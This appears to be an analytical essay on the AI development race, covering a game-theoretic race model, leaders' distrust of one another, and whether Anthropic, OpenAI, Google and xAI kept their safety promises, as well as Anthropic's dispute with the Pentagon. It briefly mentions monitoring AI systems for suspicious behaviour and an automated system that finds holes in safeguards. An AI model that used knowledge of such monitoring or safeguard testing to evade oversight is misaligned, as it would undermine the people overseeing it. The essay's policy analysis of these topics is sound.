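*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a fuller model in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

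A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. It doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

A leader with good motives could still have high enmity. If Musk sincerely believed that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, he would have considered an AI that worked perfectly for Hassabis nearly as bad as one that killed everybody. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei told colleagues that the court battle between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin. He may have been exaggerating, but someone who meant it would have an enmity close to 1 towards both Altman and Musk.

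The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. These balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

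or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more, and less careful when there are more of them or they dislike each other more.

If every team knows the others' skill, the outcome depends on the skill gap between the top two teams. The second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower by more than this gap, so a large gap lets the leader be careful. The leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

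With *μ* = 2, the formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues analyze give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own.

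More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one winner, a single moment of decision and precautions that always slow development, while real companies release new AI systems every few months and some safety work improves their products. The direction of the results is more useful than their size, but it still needs careful interpretation. For instance, it doesn't justify AI companies being secretive about everything. A rival who can see from benchmark scores how close he is may hurry, but evidence that a company is keeping its safety promises may make him less afraid of losing to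 it. Askell and colleagues think that openness about intentions and actions can build trust in this way.

### Cowen's account of the leaders

In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) attributes most of what the leaders do to sincere distrust of one another. He wrote the post after reading Roose's book, whose main theme he takes to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen therefore thinks it is too cynical to say the race is just about money, which they all have plenty of, and says we should believe them when they claim altruistic motives.

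He thinks the leaders want power, in the broad sense of being able to achieve things before their rivals do, and that they see their own power as closely correlated with the good of the world. In his view, they sincerely worry about safety but worry more about losing the race.

Strong evidence that the leaders distrust each other appears in private emails from before any of these companies made money, and in what the leaders say about each other now. The reasons for the distrust are less clear. Amodei may distrust Altman because of broken promises, arguments over credit, or both, and he might not be able to separate the two himself. Cowen's account also makes the leaders' altruism very hard to test, because a leader who thinks his own victory is best for everyone will behave much like one who only wants to win.

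Cowen suggests watching how much the companies spend on compute, and notes that this spending was still accelerating while their leaders talked about a pause. Spending is a good test of whether they are racing but not of why, since someone who wanted only money would buy the chips too.

He would like all the companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level so that the market stays competitive. In the model where everyone knows everyone's skill, this is the worst possible result, because no company is far enough ahead to slow down for safety. Askell and colleagues also expect close competitors to find it harder to cooperate. The disagreement is about whether it is more dangerous for one company to have too much power or for the leading company to have too little time to be careful. A clear lead would give that company more time, though it might not use it.

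### They cannot all be the safest

At most one company can be the safest. If five leaders each think it is theirs, at least four are wrong.

One of them may still be right, so this doesn't refute the argument, but a leader needs to be confident that he is the one. In the two-leader example, either leader may have the companies the wrong way round, so that his own would bring the 20% risk and his rival's the 10%. If he is 75% sure that his company is the safer one, the gap he expects between their risks shrinks from ten percentage points to five, and racing gains him nothing. He should race only if he is more than 75% sure, and if both leaders are that sure, one of them is badly mistaken.

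We should expect mistakes of this kind because the estimates flatter the people who make them. A leader with a stake in the answer can deceive himself. He also knows his own good intentions directly, but often knows his rivals through old quarrels. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, which is good evidence that their fear is real. But a leader can't have believed that his own company was the safest before he had one, so we should be more suspicious of that belief than of the fear.

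Musk's testimony is an example. Axios reported that he told the court the way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money on it, and that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit company. He avoided elaborating because SpaceX was in the quiet period before its public offering. He could reply that a for-profit run by him is still safer than one run by Altman, but that is the judgement outsiders have least reason to accept from him.

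Racing can also make the estimate out of date. A founder who thought his company would bring a 10% risk may have been picturing it before it had to keep up with competitors. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, says staff at these companies keep asking themselves "Are we the good guys?" He thinks those who scale up the models are doing something wrong.

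The best reply is that companies do differ, and it would be strange to treat the most careful and most reckless developers as equally dangerous because both call themselves careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic responded that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI (Fortune (2025)). Amodei told Bloomberg that he trusts some people at other companies. That position is more modest than the one Huang attributed to him, but it also weakens his case for racing against the people he trusts.

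### Making the rivals one fears

Musk and Amodei each founded a company to beat OpenAI, which they considered dangerous, after helping to build it. Musk had been its main early donor. Amodei led the team that launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that put OpenAI ahead, and then left because he didn't trust its leaders.

The effect on competition was immediate. On the day OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In January, someone warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In February, Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve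 something significant within six to nine months.

A more trusted company's lead doesn't necessarily keep less trusted companies far behind, either. When a lawyer asked Musk in court why he had used OpenAI's technology to train xAI's models if he considered it dangerous, Musk answered that using other AIs was standard practice. So a careful company that advances the frontier may also help careless ones.

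Defenders of the founders can answer that Google would have built powerful AI anyway, perhaps with less public discussion of the danger. A new company can also improve how the others behave, as Anthropic may have done with its frontier safety framework. Amodei now hopes that the trustworthy companies will agree on standards and leave the rest little choice but to follow. We can't be sure whether OpenAI and Anthropic made AI safer, because we can't see how the past ten years would have gone without them. But in 2015 Altman treated the arrival of AI as fixed and considered only who should build it. He left out the effects of his own entry, which probably changed how soon AI would come and how many companies would compete to build it.

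### What about China?

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese developers might not. Altman wrote in 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to protect America's lead, and President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter urging Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously before Nazi Germany built one. VandeHei says Amodei wants to reach superintelligence before the reckless do, but that it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman.

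China makes the "better us than them" argument stronger because no court or regulator has power over both sides. The argument gets stronger the closer China is. In our example, the risk of catastrophe falls by two percentage points if both leaders hold back. Suppose they think a Chinese winner would bring a 35% risk of catastrophe, against an average of 15% if one of them wins. Holding back is still better unless it raises China's chance of winning from zero to more than 10%. If they also think a Chinese superintelligence would be half as bad as a catastrophe even if it didn't cause one, the limit falls to about 4%. So a leader could reasonably refuse to slow down if China was a few weeks behind. If China was two years behind, he could use some of that time for safety. Anthropic has used the fear of less careful developers to justify dropping its promise to pause.

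But fear of China doesn't explain why American companies race against each other. Altman's email proposing OpenAI named Google as the rival, Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI to compete with Google and OpenAI. A leader who mainly feared China should care much less about which American company wins and be eager to pool researchers and chips with the others.

Szilard's experience is also less reassuring than it sounds. He had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939 and could not have known how badly the German project would go. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, although Szilard tried to prevent the bomb's use on Japan. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had copied from the American design with help from spies inside the project.

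## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

This section starts with Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework and it has done more than its rivals to present itself as the careful company. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance.

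### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required tighter security and better protection against misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", where scaling means training more powerful models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

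The promise always allowed for exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy made the exception much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how risky AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

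The policy had its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help a novice make a biological weapon. Although Anthropic was not sure the model had reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, it activated them, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. However, about a week earlier it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against some insiders with access to the systems that handle its models.

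Anthropic (2026) says that it could do all this alone and at reasonable cost, so the episode shows that the company would keep a moderately expensive promise. Keeping its promise to pause, however, could have left it behind its competitors.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it added

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026, and the promise to pause was gone.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
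|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No promise to pause |
| Rivals are less careful | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for the most capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
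| A model can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must argue in writing that the risk is acceptable | No such threshold |
| Public reporting | Mostly a document for each new model | Also a safety roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months |

According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders would judge both conditions themselves, and the first will rarely be met while three companies are close together at the frontier.

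Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It also promised to try hard to match a rival whose protections were more effective, if it could do so at a similar cost. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other areas. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards these goals but does not treat them as "hard commitments". Its risk reports estimate the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead.

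### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and he denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy also made Anthropic less honest with itself. If staff concluded that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or build extremely expensive defences. They therefore had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. RAND, an American think tank, describes the strongest of these defences, against the most capable governments, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky argues more generally that a company can't foresee the circumstances well enough to bind itself wisely. He has written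 down when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, but has not published the document. (He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, so his family has billions of dollars at stake.)

Anthropic's other explanation is that its test results were unclear. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. But once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and the results did not prove that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, companies have released more powerful models.

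Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to agree with most of it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra danger from its own models. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

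They also think Anthropic has done less than its own reasoning calls for. If a company that is careful alone will fall behind its competitors, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind them all. It could also have made easy promises that depend on nobody else, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before deploying its most capable models.

### A broken promise, an honest revision, or both?

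Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the policy later, but he still thinks it broke promises that people had relied on. His best evidence is what Anthropic's staff used to say. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

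Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Semafor reported that, after the change, a member of Anthropic's board defended the more flexible approach as preferable to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", though the purpose of a binding commitment is to hold a company to its promise when it later changes its mind.

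The change was both an honest revision and a broken promise. It was honest because Anthropic announced it, gave its reasons, and acted before the old policy forced it to either pause or break the rules. The policy had always allowed for amendments. But a promise to pause matters only if competitors keep going, and Anthropic dropped the promise because they would. It knew in 2023 that it had rivals. To its credit, its original policy included an exception in case they were careless, but the new policy goes further, since Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the stricter safeguards. The new policy also replaces a promise that would have been very hard to keep with goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking its word.

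By the standard of contract law, Anthropic could have broken its promise even though the promise never came due. A builder who announces in March that he will not start work in June has usually broken the contract in March, and the customer can sue without waiting until June. He has still behaved better than a builder who says nothing and fails to turn up.

### The threshold arrived nine months later

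One of the highest thresholds in Anthropic's old policy concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had defined it as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. At that point, the company would have had to either have security strong enough to resist theft by governments or pause. Version 3.0 kept a similar threshold but made that level of security a recommendation for the industry.

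Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the current version of the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. To meet this version, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, with AI plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase. On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

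Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to do fairly little that was new, and it did not have to slow down. Under its policy, it pursues the relevant goals in its roadmap, which include recording all its critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment, and it must describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

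Anthropic gave up the promise in February, and in November it reached roughly the situation the promise was written for. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought in February that there was a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. The comparison with the old policy isn't exact, because Anthropic has changed the definition and might well have amended the old rules anyway.

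Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

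In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

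"Less than a factor of 2" was true on Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie. But the company's duties changed at exactly 2, and readers would have learned far more from "about 2, and possibly over it". The word "expect" makes the omission more serious, because a company that thinks it is just below 2 and speeding up has some reason to expect to pass 2. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was probably too high.

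The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for anyone who fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same explanation.

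Anthropic disclosed the November decision in the prospectus for its share offering. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus may have been more direct than the risk report because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, although Anthropic had also had three more months of evidence by then.

### What Anthropic has kept

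Anthropic has published its risk reports on schedule, in February and August 2026, and they have been more useful than sceptics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt them, because the company revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. One was that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a serious gap in the safeguard that is Anthropic's best example of a kept promise, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic also kept its promise to report.

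It has also invited criticism of the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the first report, though the policy did not yet require an outside review. In its updated review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic also reports that it met one roadmap goal early. It had promised to build a system that would be better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October 2026, it announced that the system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Some safeguards also have a commercial cost. Anthropic acknowledged that its biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 made the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because they sent many such requests to an older model.

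### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, a problem it called superalignment. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to the promised 20%. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do on safety and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

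OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept this promise. The promise is also hard to check because the words "secured to date" fixed the amount at what the company had in 2023. If its computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 7% of the whole after one year and 2% after two. Critics therefore can't prove a breach by showing only that safety research got a small share in 2024. But OpenAI promised four years of support and closed the team in less than one, and people who were there say that it didn't supply the computers even while the team existed. The evidence that it broke the promise is strong, though it comes mostly from former employees.

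### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Former employees are often the only people who can tell the public about a broken promise. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that they had signed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected this to lose him about $1.7 million, which he estimated was 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is evidence that he believed his own warnings, because he would hardly have accepted such a loss to stay free to repeat them if he didn't.

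Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said that the clause should not have existed, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then reported that his signature was on 2023 company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares, though this does not prove that he read the clause. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Anthropic had put similar restrictions in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it told the people who had signed them that they were free to speak.

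OpenAI hadn't promised to let former staff criticise it, so the agreements did not break a safety commitment. But they made it harder to find out whether OpenAI was breaking any, so the lack of complaints from people who left before May 2024 is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI backed down within days of the first article, although no court or regulator had forced it to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

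OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety promises, like Anthropic's, can depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly allows its adoption of some measures to depend on whether others adopt them.

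A good argument for these clauses is that if a careless rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a careful company may protect hardly anyone by holding back a similar one. But when every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its rival's are comparable, usually without seeing how they work.

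The most valuable part of OpenAI's clause is the requirement to announce an adjustment, since outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used the exception. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards lets rivals raise its standard to some extent, but Anthropic need not match them if the cost isn't comparable.

### Late paperwork at Google and xAI

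The promises that Google and xAI have had trouble keeping were mostly easy ones. At the White House in 2023, Google promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering the model's safety tests and limitations. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, to the public on March 25, 2025, but published no safety information until about three weeks later, in a six-page document that outside experts found short on detail. It published a fuller report at the end of April.

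Google said that the March release was experimental and that it publishes such documents when a model becomes generally available. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. Google may well have done the tests on time. But calling the release experimental is a weak excuse, because people were already using the model and the document is partly meant to inform them. OpenAI made a similar excuse that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model was not at the frontier.

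The companies that signed the Seoul pledges promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI published a draft in time, but it applied only to models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would revise the draft within three months, but in May the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final version on August 20, about six weeks after it released Grok 4, its most powerful model at the time.

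xAI doesn't seem to have explained the delay. It would have cost very little to write the document on time, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation. Neglect is a better one. Musk has since said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, which Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's August report, called "bonkers crazy".

### What the scorecards found

These cases are not a random sample, because journalists and critics look for failures. Three studies have compared companies more systematically.

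*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024 against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House promises, using only what each company had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

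By the end of 2025, twelve of the roughly twenty companies that had signed the Seoul pledges had published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said at what level of capability they would stop development. So when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, few rivals had a comparable one.

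The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire, organized it under 35 headings, and had outside experts grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI and Meta got D. No company got better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The institute's politics may have influenced its choice of headings, but the companies rank in much the same order in other assessments.

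All three studies depend heavily on what companies disclose, which can make a company look better or worse than it is. A company may score zero for security because its security is poor, or because it sensibly keeps the details from attackers. OpenAI got the best score on its White House promises although, according to its former staff, it had broken its far more expensive promise about superalignment, which was not on the list. A study based on public documents also would not have found the exit agreements before Vox did, or shown that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to 2 than its public wording suggested.

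Scores of this kind also tend to give promises that are easy to keep the same weight as promises that are hard to keep. Suppose a company makes nine promises to publish documents and one to stop when its models become too dangerous. If it publishes everything but breaks the promise to stop, it gets 90%, but it would get 100% if it withdrew that promise first.

### Which promises survive?

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check it? | What happened |
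|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: activate ASL-3 safeguards | Moderate | Partly | Kept, with a long gap for contractors |
| Anthropic: publish regular risk reports | Low | Yes | Kept so far |
| Google: report on each significant new model | Low | Yes | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI: finish its framework within three months | Low | Yes | About three months late |
| OpenAI: give 20% of its 2023 compute to superalignment | High | No | Broken, according to former staff |
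| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Potentially enormous | Partly | Withdrawn before it came due |

Whether companies keep a safety promise seems to depend mostly on how much it demands of them. They have usually kept the promises that demanded little, though sometimes late, and both of the very demanding ones failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, goes further. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that AI companies renege on every safety promise that demands a lot of them "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception is Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to accept one from Google that came with a promised ethics board. Yudkowsky's claim is too harsh on Anthropic, which did pay for the ASL-3 safeguards. But his prediction has held up well for the promises that matter most, since no company has yet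 kept a public safety promise that threatened its position in the race.

AI companies have failed to keep demanding safety promises even when the promises were precise, but precision has made the failures easier to see. Anthropic's promise to pause was clear enough that the company had to withdraw it openly and defend itself. OpenAI never had to announce anything because its promise was vague, and outsiders still argue about what 20% meant. xAI set clear deadlines, so a watchdog could point to a date the company had missed.

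Enforceability is harder to judge because no court or regulator could have enforced any of the promises in the table when the companies made them. The nearest substitute for enforcement was embarrassment. It quickly led OpenAI to abandon its exit agreements, which was easy to do, but it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. California's law may provide a better test, although it gives companies a reason to publish frameworks that are easy to follow.

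Mowshowitz now takes such policies "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a company to move a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model is below it but obviously dangerous. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions this way so far. But if a company follows its policies only when it agrees with them, the public has to trust the company's judgement, which the policies were supposed to make less necessary.

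## What do the companies do when safety conflicts with revenue or political favour?

Anthropic's two restrictions on how the US military could use Claude are probably the most expensive safety limits an AI company has kept. Its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to treat Anthropic as a national security risk unless the company dropped both restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

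### The dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

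Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anybody's life. On weapons, his objection was narrow. He argued only that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which he thought might one day be critical to national defence, and Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations.

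On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would name it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other federal agencies. Two days later Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, the ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

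The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. Officials told Axios they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

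The courts have disagreed about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that it had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Lin noted that Michael wrote "we are very close here" about a contract on March 4, the day after the date on the formal designation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026) and held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

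On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the court probably would.

### How much did Anthropic risk?

The $200 million contract was worth less than four days of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, based on growth rates the company later reported. The designation threatened much more. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts.

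Amodei sounded much calmer when he addressed customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Each account suited its audience, but both could be true, because the formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, describing the threat to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk. The judges also accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

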